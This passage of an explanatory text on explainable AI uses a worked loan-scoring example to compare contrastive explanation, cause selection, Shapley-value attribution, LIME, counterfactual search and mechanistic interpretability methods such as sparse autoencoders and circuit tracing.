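The recipient's reply can send the explainer back to an earlier step. Miller illustrates this with an invented conversation between a person and a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. The person asks why the program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When asked how it knows the number of legs, it highlights the ones it counted. When asked how it knows that spiders have eight, it points to its training examples. The person then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods. These answers draw on the image, the training data and the system's purpose, so a record of this one classification would not have been enough to produce them all.

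Our loan applicant could also ask several things after reading the letter:

- "What counts as low debt?" needs only clearer wording, if the bank has the limit on record.
- "Did my credit history help?" sends the bank back to selection. The analyst has already found that the score would have been 50 with a short history.
- "If I had low debt, could I close my oldest account?" sends it back to extraction, because no earlier test combined low debt with a short history. The new test gives a score of 80, which is enough.
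- "But I repaid that debt in March" changes the question. The bank now has to check its data before it says anything more about the model.

In Zhong's scheme, feedback updates the question and its context, and the relevant steps run again. Sado and colleagues add that answering a request for more information may require a different technique or medium.

Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI*, describe the whole exchange as one function that runs repeatedly:

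*p*(*D*, *E<sub>t</sub>*, *i<sub>t</sub>*) = *E<sub>t+1</sub>*

*D* is the thing to be explained, *E<sub>t</sub>* is the explanation so far, and *i<sub>t</sub>* is what the user does next. In the loan example, *E*<sub>0</sub> might be the refusal notice alone, and *i*<sub>0</sub> a request to see the score with low debt. *E*<sub>1</sub> would then be the notice plus the score of 90. The exchange continues until the user is satisfied.

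In this design, the recipient selects the information. Sovrano and colleagues argue that a fixed explanation of anything complicated will either leave out something some users need or be so long that they can't find it. They also point out that a program that selected information for the user would be another automated system that needs explaining.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the design relies heavily on recipients. An applicant who doesn't suspect that income and debt interact is unlikely to ask about it. Satisfaction is also a poor reason to stop explaining, since the applicant who heard from the clerk about a short credit history was probably satisfied too. If both sides constructed the explanation together, the bank could raise points that the applicant had not thought of.

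### What different research programmes cover

Few research programmes cover all six processes. Work on interpretable models, such as the loan formula, makes extraction a matter of reading the model. The later processes are still needed, and Zhong notes that even an interpretable model needs someone to communicate the relevant result. Sokol and Flach hold that explainability requires reasoning about what a transparent model reveals, in light of background knowledge and a particular context. If the bank only posts the formula, the applicant has to do that reasoning.

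Some software agents also make extraction easy. Sado and colleagues describe agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals and keep a log of them. A program searches the log when someone asks for an explanation, so most of the work is selecting what to cite. For example, an explanation of why a boy opened a window could cite his belief that someone was outside or his goal of seeing who it was.

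Feature attribution methods focus on extraction and largely fix the question in advance. LIME and SHAP calculate how much each input contributed, whether or not the user asked for that. Selection and communication may consist only of showing the largest contributions in a bar chart. Few of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted included a user study, so most research of this kind doesn't test what people understood.

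Much mechanistic interpretability research stops even earlier, before communication to lay people. A typical result identifies a circuit, a group of connected parts in a network that perform some task. In Zhong's scheme, reading such a circuit counts as interpreting the model, and an experiment that changes the circuit counts as post hoc analysis. For the loan model, the finding would be that the single internal unit detects a steady income and low debt. Other researchers can use this finding as is. To help the refused applicant, someone would still have to work out that the unit's output was 0 in this case, connect that to the missing 30 points and write a sentence about debt. Such research can achieve its aim of scientific understanding and still leave most of the applicant's needs unmet.

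Self-explanation combines extraction with communication, and systems did this before chatbots became common. Palacio and colleagues discuss MDNet, a network that diagnoses bladder cancer from images. For each word of its written diagnosis, MDNet produces a 14 × 14 grid of weights meant to show where in the image it was "paying attention". Its developers trained the diagnosis and the grids together, so the explanation is part of the model's output. Other researchers have disputed whether such attention weights show what caused an output.

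A chatbot that explains a refusal in fluent prose may leave even less to check, because there may be no findings separate from the explanation itself. Zhong treats a case as unresolved if all that is available is a generated rationale that nobody can trace to evidence. A bank could avoid this by having an ordinary program run the loan formula and record the scores of 60 and 90 before a language model writes the letter. An auditor could then compare the letter with the recorded scores.

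## Posing the question and selecting the causes to report

An applicant with a steady income, high debt and a short credit history scores 50 and asks the bank why it refused the loan. The bank could truthfully cite the debt, the short history or its own cut-off of 70. To choose among these, it needs to know what the applicant thinks should have happened instead, which is called the contrast case. The contrast case completes the question and later determines which causes answer it, so it makes sense to treat posing the question and selecting the causes together, even though extraction comes between them.

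### Why this rather than that

The most important finding in Miller's review of the social sciences is that people who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened rather than Q, and they often leave Q unsaid. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) retells a story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks. Sutton answered, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

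People tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, so Q is usually what they expected. An explainer who knows Q also knows roughly what the recipient doesn't understand. Someone who asks why a program labelled a picture a crow rather than a magpie already knows it shows a bird. It helps to point out that magpies have white markings, but not to point out the beak and feathers, which both birds have.

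The philosopher Peter Lipton turned this into a rule, the difference condition. The answer must name a difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of P that was present while the corresponding cause of Q was absent. Our applicant's high debt meets the condition because it helped to cause the refusal, and low debt, which would have helped to cause an approval, was absent. Steady income doesn't meet it, since every approved applicant has a steady income too. Nor does the short credit history, since the bank also approves people with short histories.

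David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, which compares what happened with what would have happened if Q had occurred. For example, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979, because it would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. Working out what would have happened is guesswork for human decisions, but a bank can run the imagined application through its loan model.

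Dennis Temple objected that contrastive questions need no special treatment, because "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?", and an ordinary explanation of that combined fact would answer it. Lipton replied that explaining the combined fact would require a full account of P and another of not-Q, which is far more than the person asking wants. Lipton seems right about what counts as a good answer, even if Temple is right about what has to be true for the question to make sense. A full account of why our applicant was refused would include the 20 points that everyone gets, which wouldn't help anyone who had expected a loan understand the refusal.

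Some questions may really have no contrast case. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller adopts, distinguish plain questions from three contrastive kinds.

| Contrast case | Example | What the answer would cite |
|---|---|---|
| Another outcome for the same application | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | The applicant's high debt |
| Another applicant | Why did you refuse me when you approved my neighbour? | A fact that differs between them and affects the decision |
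| The same applicant at another time | Why did you refuse me when you approved me last year? | New debt, or a change in the bank's formula |
| None | How did you arrive at this decision? | The whole calculation |

A contrastive answer leaves out whatever the two cases share, which keeps it short but can hide something important. The bank applies the same cut-off to the applicant and the neighbour, so an explanation that compares them leaves it out, even though both would have got a loan if the cut-off had been 50. Someone who wants to challenge the bank's policy needs to compare it with another policy, such as a different bank's.

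### One score and three comparisons

The contrast case affects numerical explanations just as much. To explain our applicant's score of 50, an analyst can start from another applicant's facts, change them one at a time to match our applicant's, and record how each change affects the score.

| Comparison applicant | Comparison score | Effect of steady income | Effect of high debt | Effect of short history |
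|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteady income, high debt, short history | 20 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income, low debt, long history | 90 | 0 | −30 | −10 |
| Steady income, low debt, short history | 80 | 0 | −30 | 0 |

In the top row, steady income accounts for the whole difference of 30 points. In the middle row, debt accounts for 30 of the 40 missing points and credit history for the other 10. In the bottom row, debt accounts for the whole difference. All three answers are correct, but the first explains why the applicant scored 50 rather than 20, the second why the score was not 90, and the third why it was not 80.

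A refused applicant probably wants the answer in the bottom row. The top row compares two people whom the bank refused, so it can't explain a refusal. The middle row explains why the applicant fell short of the best possible score, but a loan doesn't require that score. An applicant who read it might try to build a longer credit history, but that alone wouldn't be enough to get the loan.

These sums are easy because income and debt never both differ. Suppose the comparison applicant instead had an unsteady income, low debt and a long history, and scored 30. If the analyst changes income first, steady income adds 60 points and high debt then takes away 30. If the analyst changes debt first, it has no effect, and steady income then adds only 30. Choosing a contrast case therefore doesn't always settle how much each cause contributed. Shapley values, a common way to divide such joint effects,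 average each cause's contribution over the possible orders.

### Whom should the bank use for comparison?

American lenders face this choice whenever they refuse credit, because the law requires them to disclose the principal reasons, at least on request. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule by the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), accepts two methods for choosing those reasons from a credit score, and any other that gives similar results. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants.

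These two methods can give different reasons. Suppose that nine in ten of the bank's applicants have a long credit history, and one in five has both a steady income and low debt. The average applicant then gets 9 points for credit history and 6 for combining a steady income with low debt. Our applicant gets no points for either, so the comparison with all applicants puts credit history first. Compared with people who scored 80, the lowest passing score, our applicant falls short only on debt. Both methods follow the official interpretation, but the first leads with a reason that made no difference to the decision.

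Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing refused applicants with a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused rather than approved, and to help applicants see where they fell short. The paper examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure allows such a reference, but its published example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor. This resembles the comparison with a score of 90 in the loan model, and could likewise highlight shortcomings that many successful applicants share.

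Even if lenders had to compare refused applicants with people who barely passed, the reasons they report could depend on which of those people they chose. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and trained a model to predict default. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between these two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same comparison group, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason more than the model's errors did.

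One of their applicants had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of its members had ever paid late, so late payment was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. The 32% also comes from simulated data, so a real lender's figure could be quite different.

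### Hidden comparisons

A lender that follows these rules has to think about the comparison, but users of explanation software may not realise that they are making one. Many feature attribution methods measure each feature's contribution from a reference input, or baseline, which is the contrast case. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of reference as the answer to "Compared to what?" and report that many gradient-based tools use a baseline of all zeros.

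In the loan model, all zeros means an applicant with an unsteady income, high debt and a short history. A tool with this default would therefore produce the top row of the table of comparisons, with +30 for steady income and 0 for everything else. The bank would be explaining a refusal by citing the only factor in the applicant's favour. Worse, an auditor who saw the 0 next to debt could conclude that debt played no part, when it was the deciding factor. The tool's arithmetic is correct, but its result answers a different question from the one the user asked.

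Baselines other than zero can also have this fault. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the result. For the loan model, a mean baseline might be an applicant with half a steady income, which no real applicant has. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), different sets of background data define different target values, so two analysts who use different background data are estimating different quantities, however many samples they take.

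Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these choices, and they offer a ten-item checklist for doing so. Such reporting would help other researchers, but a loan applicant will not read a methods section. A simpler remedy is to state the contrast in the explanation itself: "Compared with applicants who only just qualified, you lost 30 points because of your debt."

When the recipient hasn't given a contrast, someone still has to choose one. Lipton thought it wouldn't help to read "Why P?" as "Why P rather than not-P?", because the answer would have to include every cause of P. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default. A system that detects glaucoma, for example, could compare a patient with typical people who don't have the disease. The system should use what is normal among people who got the other outcome. At a bank that refuses most applicants, the typical applicant was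 also refused, so comparing a refused applicant with the typical one wouldn't explain the refusal.

### How people choose among causes

Several causes may remain after the explainer has fixed the contrast, and people don't usually report them all. Miller reviews criteria that influence which ones they choose.

Abnormality is one of the best-known criteria for selecting causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told participants about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car. In one version of the story he had taken an unusual route home, and in the other he had taken his usual route but left work early. Participants imagined they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". Those who read about the unusual route were more likely to change the route, and those who read about the early departure were more likely to change the time. When participants imagined being relatives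 of the truck's teenage driver, who had taken drugs, they more often changed something the driver had done. The choice of cause therefore depended on the person's point of view as well as on the events, and not simply on which event was least probable.

People also focus on causes that someone could have controlled. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late and found his wife unconscious. She later died. Four things had delayed him: a decision to stop at a bar and three events outside his control, such as heavy traffic. Participants overwhelmingly chose to mentally undo the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. They were less inclined to undo a stop he was forced to make, such as one for an asthma attack.

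Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne used a similar story to test the effect of social norms. In their version, the man controlled all the stops, but some were more socially acceptable than others. Participants were more likely to name the inappropriate stops, such as stopping for a burger, as causes. Denis Hilton and colleagues tested the effect of intention with a scenario about an accident on an icy road. Either someone had sprayed the road with water deliberately, someone had spilled the water by mistake, or a storm had left it there. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

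These experiments give reasonable evidence about how people think about accidents and blame. The studies of Mr Jones and Mr Bianchi measured which event people would undo, which isn't quite the same as what they would give as an explanation. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to software, because a loan model has no intentions. When Miller wrote the review in 2018, he knew of no AI research that had used these biases to select causes.

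Necessity, sufficiency and robustness are easier to apply to a model. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it brings about the outcome without help from other causes. It is robust if it would still have brought about the outcome in somewhat different circumstances. For our applicant, high debt meets all three criteria. The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's debt had been low, and it refuses everyone with high debt, whatever their income or history.

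The criteria conflict when an applicant has both an unsteady income and high debt. Each is sufficient for a refusal, but neither is necessary, because correcting one would leave the other. An explainer who reported only necessary causes would therefore report neither. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's measure of responsibility deals with such cases. If *N* other things would have to change before a cause made the difference, its responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). For this applicant, income would have to change before debt made the difference, and vice versa, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. For the applicant with a steady income, the responsibility of debt is 1. In an experiment in which teams counted triangles, this measure was better than two simpler models at predicting how much responsibility players assigned to each other.

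### Causes and probabilities

Miller also argues that people prefer explanations that cite causes to ones that cite probabilities. The fact that every ball in a bag is red doesn't explain why a particular ball is red, but the fact that someone painted it does. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. A bank that told our applicant "We refuse most people like you" would also be citing a probability instead of a cause.

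The contents of the bag do explain why someone who reached into it pulled out a red ball. Statistics can therefore be causes when the question is about a process or a group. If a manager asks why the bank refused more loans in March than in February, a rise in the share of applicants with high debt is a good answer. The claim that probabilities make poor explanations is most convincing for single decisions, and Miller's review supports it more with examples like these than with experiments.

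There is better evidence on the related question of whether people prefer the explanation most likely to be true. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall described a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. Participants preferred pregnancy, which would explain all three, to three separate causes. Perhaps they thought one cause was more probable than three. Tania Lombrozo therefore told participants how common each disease was, and in some cases made the combination of diseases more likely than the single one. Many still chose the single disease. The preference weakened when they knew the separate rates, and weakened further when Lombrozo gave them the probability of the combination directly.

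This is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by how much people like them. Probabilities may make poor explanations, but people need them to decide which explanation to believe. If a tool gives one simple cause when two causes are more likely, its users will probably like the explanation and be misled by it.

### Should an explainer select as people do?

Miller mostly treats human biases as something AI researchers can use to give people the explanations they expect. He suggests that if the aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than a more likely one. That would put plausibility ahead of faithfulness, and a refused applicant would have good reason to object.

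The criteria people use to select causes can also lead an explainer to report the wrong one, even without any intent to persuade. Suppose our applicant asks why they scored 50 rather than 90, at a bank where most people have high debt and long credit histories. Their short history is abnormal and their high debt isn't, so an explainer who followed the abnormality criterion would report the history, which lowered the score by 10 points, and leave out the debt, which lowered it by 30. A preference for controllable or inappropriate acts would favour a missed payment over a young credit file, even if both lowered the score equally, and could make a refusal look more like the applicant's fault than the model warrants.

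The American rules prevent some of this. The CFPB requires lenders to disclose every principal reason and to give the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant. Its example is the age of a car, which a lender would probably leave out if it selected causes by how sensible they sounded.

The usual reason given for selecting causes is that people can't take in all of them. The story of Mr Jones is only a few paragraphs long, but Hilton's diagram of it has more than 20 events and 30 causes. *Providing personalized Explanations* gives a formal model in which recipients understand an explanation only if they can justify every premise and step, so each extra step is another they may fail to follow. The CFPB thinks giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

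This defence shows that someone has to select causes, but not that they should use the same criteria as people do. Some evidence also suggests that recipients can handle more than a minimal explanation. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people explanations of song recommendations that varied in how accurate they were and how many of the causes they covered. People who received accurate and complete explanations understood the system best, though this took more effort. Those who received accurate but incomplete ones asked for more clarification and liked them least. A song recommender is fairly simple, so this probably wouldn't hold for a list of a million weights.

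An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows why selecting causes by size alone isn't a safe alternative. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally gives 2 units to each of the pair, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the figure for use of credit would remove all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking causes by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail the applicant with an unsteady income and high debt, for whom neither change alone is enough.

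The best method therefore depends on what the recipient wants to do. An applicant looking for errors needs every fact that could have changed the decision, while one planning to reapply needs a set of changes that would together be enough to reverse it. The criteria people use to select causes can reasonably help decide which of these facts to put first, if the explanation states the contrast case and the recipient can ask for the rest.

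## Extracting explanatory information from the system

A bank can report only what someone has found out about its model. For example, suppose an approved applicant with a steady income, low debt and a short credit history scores 80, while an applicant without a steady income, low debt or a long credit history scores 20. An analyst who wants to know what accounts for the 60-point difference has four main ways to find out.

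| Route | What the analyst needs | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The model's outputs for many inputs, and a comparison case | A share of the output for each feature | It has to divide joint effects by some convention |
| Local surrogate model | The outputs for altered copies of one input, and a definition of "nearby" | A simple formula for nearby cases | The formula changes with the definition of "nearby" |
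| Counterfactual search | The model's outputs, and a measure of distance | A similar input with a different output | Several answers may be equally good, and some may be impossible |
| Mechanistic interpretability | The weights and the internal activity | The parts involved and how they connect | It takes a lot of work and covers only some behaviour |

### Dividing the score among the features

Feature attribution compares the case being explained with a baseline, here the applicant who scores 20. Many tools divide the difference using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the team, and *v*(*S*) is the score of an application that takes the features in the set *S* from our applicant and the rest from the baseline. With *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

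φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out feature *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in the set. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to that set. The first bracket weights each set so that the formula averages over all the orders in which an analyst could add the features.

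Income adds 30 points if low debt is not yet in place and 60 if it is. The four sets without income are the empty set, credit history alone, debt alone, and both together, so income's share is

(1/3 × 30) + (1/6 × 30) + (1/6 × 60) + (1/3 × 60) = 45

Low debt adds nothing when it is introduced before income and 30 points when it is introduced after, so its share is the average, 15. Credit history gets 0 because our applicant and the baseline both have a short one. The shares add up to 60, as they should.

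An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of features. That takes eight runs for the loan model but more than a billion for a model with 30 features, so most tools estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

The best-known tool is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it and proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide a model's output additively among its features that has three properties. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination with other features. This is a strong argument for Shapley values if one wants all three properties, but it doesn't settle what counts as a "missing" feature.

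Most models can't run with a blank input, so the tool has to fill in a value. It can take the value from any other applicant, or only from applicants who match on the features it has kept. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. Suppose the bank also records what phone each applicant has, the formula doesn't use it, and applicants have a new phone if and only if they have a steady income. The first approach gives the phone no credit. The second gives the phone and the income equal credit, because knowing one is as informative as knowing the other. An analyst can use the second result to see what the phone indicates about the likely score, but an auditor could easily mistake it for evidence that the bank scores people on their phones.

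### Why removing features gives different numbers

A simpler method is to remove one feature at a time from our applicant. Without the steady income, the score falls from 80 to 20, so income is credited with 60 points. Without the low debt, it falls from 80 to 50, so debt is credited with 30. These credits add up to 90, but the applicant scores only 60 points more than the baseline applicant. An analyst could instead start with the baseline applicant and add one feature at a time, but then the total is too low.

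| Method | Steady income | Low debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each feature alone to the baseline | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley values | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Remove each feature alone from the applicant | 60 | 30 | 90 |

The three methods disagree only because of the term 30*AB*, the interaction between income and debt. Those 30 points need both features. Adding either feature alone earns none of them, so neither feature gets them. Removing either feature loses all of them, so each feature gets all 30. Shapley values give each feature half. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) calls these three measurements pure, full and partial effects.

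Removing one feature at a time can also underestimate how much the features contribute. If a bank gave 30 points for a steady income, low debt, or both, removing either one from an applicant who had both would not change the score. Each feature would be credited with 0 points, even though together they earned 30.

Every row in the table is correct. If our applicant loses their job, the score will fall by 60 points. But no single change to any application moves the score by 45 or 15 points, so the Shapley values don't predict the effect of one. They divide up a total, which is useful for accounting but doesn't help in advising an applicant what to change.

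The answer also depends on which output the analyst explains. If the output is the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score, income and debt each get a Shapley value of one half, because approval requires both. The finding that income mattered three times as much as debt therefore applies only to the score.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, the local surrogate method that revealed the husky classifier's reliance on snow, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

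*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*), where *L* = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *f* is the model being explained and each *z* is an altered copy of the input, which LIME makes by switching off some of the features that are present. The weight π(*z*) shrinks as the copy gets less like the original. Normally *g* is a weighted sum of features, and Ω(*g*) penalises its complexity, for example by limiting how many features it may use.

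Our applicant has two features to switch off, which makes four copies, including the unaltered one. They score 80, 50, 20 and 20. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is

12.5 + 45*A* + 15*B*

If each change cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the best fit is

0.8 + 54*A* + 24*B*

As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the two coefficients approach 60 and 30. In this example, adjusting one setting therefore changes LIME's coefficients from the Shapley values to the removal values. In a survey of 34 users by Moshkovitz and colleagues, nine reported unclear parameter choices as a problem.

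Lundberg and Lee noticed that one choice of weights makes LIME's fit produce Shapley values exactly. Their resulting method, Kernel SHAP, forces the formula to match the model for both the original input and the baseline. LIME doesn't require this, and the first formula above predicts 72.5 for our applicant instead of 80.

With only four possible copies, sampling error isn't an issue. For larger inputs, LIME draws copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that this sampling adds uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Users can check for it by running the tool several times and seeing whether the leading features stay the same.

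Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. The units of explanation may not suit the behaviour, as when a model labels sepia photographs "retro" and LIME can only highlight patches of the picture. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will describe it well. LIME can measure how badly the weighted sum fits the altered copies, and they suggest reporting this to the user.

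### Searching for the nearest different outcome

A counterfactual search doesn't have to divide anything. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) looks for an altered input *x*′ by solving

min<sub>*x*′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises outputs that differ from the target *y*′, and the second penalises distance from the original input *x*. The program starts from a random *x*′, adjusts it to reduce the total, and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats this from other starting points, because a search can get stuck on a poor solution.

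Our approved applicant would have been refused if their income had been unsteady or their debt had been high. Either change alone would have been enough, so the search has no basis for choosing between them, and a tool that reports only one does not show the user the other.

The results depend heavily on the distance measure. The paper tries several on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The program had to find changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, it gave some students a race of −0.3 or 0.9, although the data used only 0 and 1. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it gave some students impossible grade averages, such as 8.4 and −1.6.

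The recommended measure divides each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. This favours counterfactuals that change few features, and with this measure the program mostly changed only the exam score. For the two Black students in the example, it also changed race, which exposed the network's bias. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect.

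Even this measure needs adapting for the loan model, because it divides by the typical variation, calculated as the median absolute deviation. For a yes-or-no fact, that deviation is zero whenever more than half of the applicants give the same answer.

Searches can also find tiny, meaningless changes. Attackers use nearly the same calculation to make adversarial images, in which changes too small for people to notice make a classifier give a different label. Such an image is a nearby input with a different output, but it explains very little to a person. The 2017 paper concludes that counterfactuals will not be reliable for images until researchers can better describe what makes an image realistic.

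Later research has produced many more search methods without finding a best one. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods can produce quite different counterfactuals, and that the usual criteria conflict. For example, the smallest change may be unrealistic, while a realistic one may involve many features. Stefanowski's group runs several methods and discards any counterfactual that another at least matches on every criterion and beats on at least one. This makes the choice more systematic, although someone still has to choose the criteria.

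The 2017 paper also responds to the objection that these searches ignore cause and effect among the features. It notes that one purpose of counterfactuals is to help people find errors in their data. If the bank has recorded someone's debt wrongly, correcting the record doesn't change their income, so it is reasonable to treat the two as independent. This response works for auditing, but not for advice such as going back to university, which can also change a person's income.

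### Taking the network apart

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens between input and output. In the loan model, the single internal unit contributes 30 of our applicant's 80 points. If the analyst changes its output from 1 to 0, the score drops to 50 and the model refuses the loan, which confirms the unit's role. This account also avoids the dispute over how to divide the interaction, because it assigns those 30 points to the part that detects the combination.

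Units in large networks are harder to name because many respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units. A "feature" here is something the network detects internally, not an input such as income.

To find such features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity *x* of one layer, converts it into a longer list of features *h*, and reconstructs the activity as *x̂*:

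*h* = ReLU(*W*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>1</sub>), *x̂* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>2</sub>

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a standard version, training minimises |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub>, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second keeps most features at zero for any given input. The reconstruction always loses some information. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, which is only a guess at this stage.

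Next, researchers trace which features or components influence one another and the output, which gives them a circuit. To test it, they switch off or replace some of its parts and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the circuit.

An early example in a language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, which studies how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from him, and others copy the remaining name. When the researchers disabled the copying heads, backup heads partly replaced them. A test that only removed parts would therefore have underestimated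 how much the copying heads normally contribute, much like the removal test at the bank where either feature was enough.

### How much of a large model researchers can explain

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder with 30 million features. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the prompt activated features related to Texas, which promoted the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, since a model that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would not respond this way.

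The researchers' method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Even in those cases, the graphs leave out what determines which earlier words the model attends to, and they include error terms for activity that the features don't reproduce. The success rate also doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the method can explain, because the researchers chose the prompts and most were short.

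Sparse autoencoders did less well when researchers compared them with simpler tools on practical tasks. One such tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples of a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested both on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts or steering a model's output. Asking for the desired output in the prompt worked best for steering.

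Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders, including on requests unlike the training examples, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These comparisons put autoencoders at somewhat of a disadvantage, because someone who can label examples of a concept already knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). For example, a bank can fit a probe if it already suspects its model of using late rent payments. If it has no suspicion, it needs a method that suggests candidate concepts, which it can then check with a simpler test.

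The leading groups drew different conclusions about what to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe moving from complete reverse-engineering to specific safety problems, using measurable tasks and trying simple methods first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the broader goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027 in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make the models themselves simpler to study. For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), they trained small language models with most weights fixed at zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

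Scale is the basic obstacle to complete reverse-engineering because, as Karimi points out, people can't follow billions of low-level parts. Nanda's group and Amodei both avoid needing a full account, since someone can detect a particular problem without understanding the rest of the model.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

An extraction method can produce sensible-looking results that have little to do with the model. In the best-known demonstration, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests and applied them to methods that produce heatmaps for image classifiers.

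The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map ought to change. The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the answers, so its maps ought to differ from the original's. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map of a CT scan, the map couldn't be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

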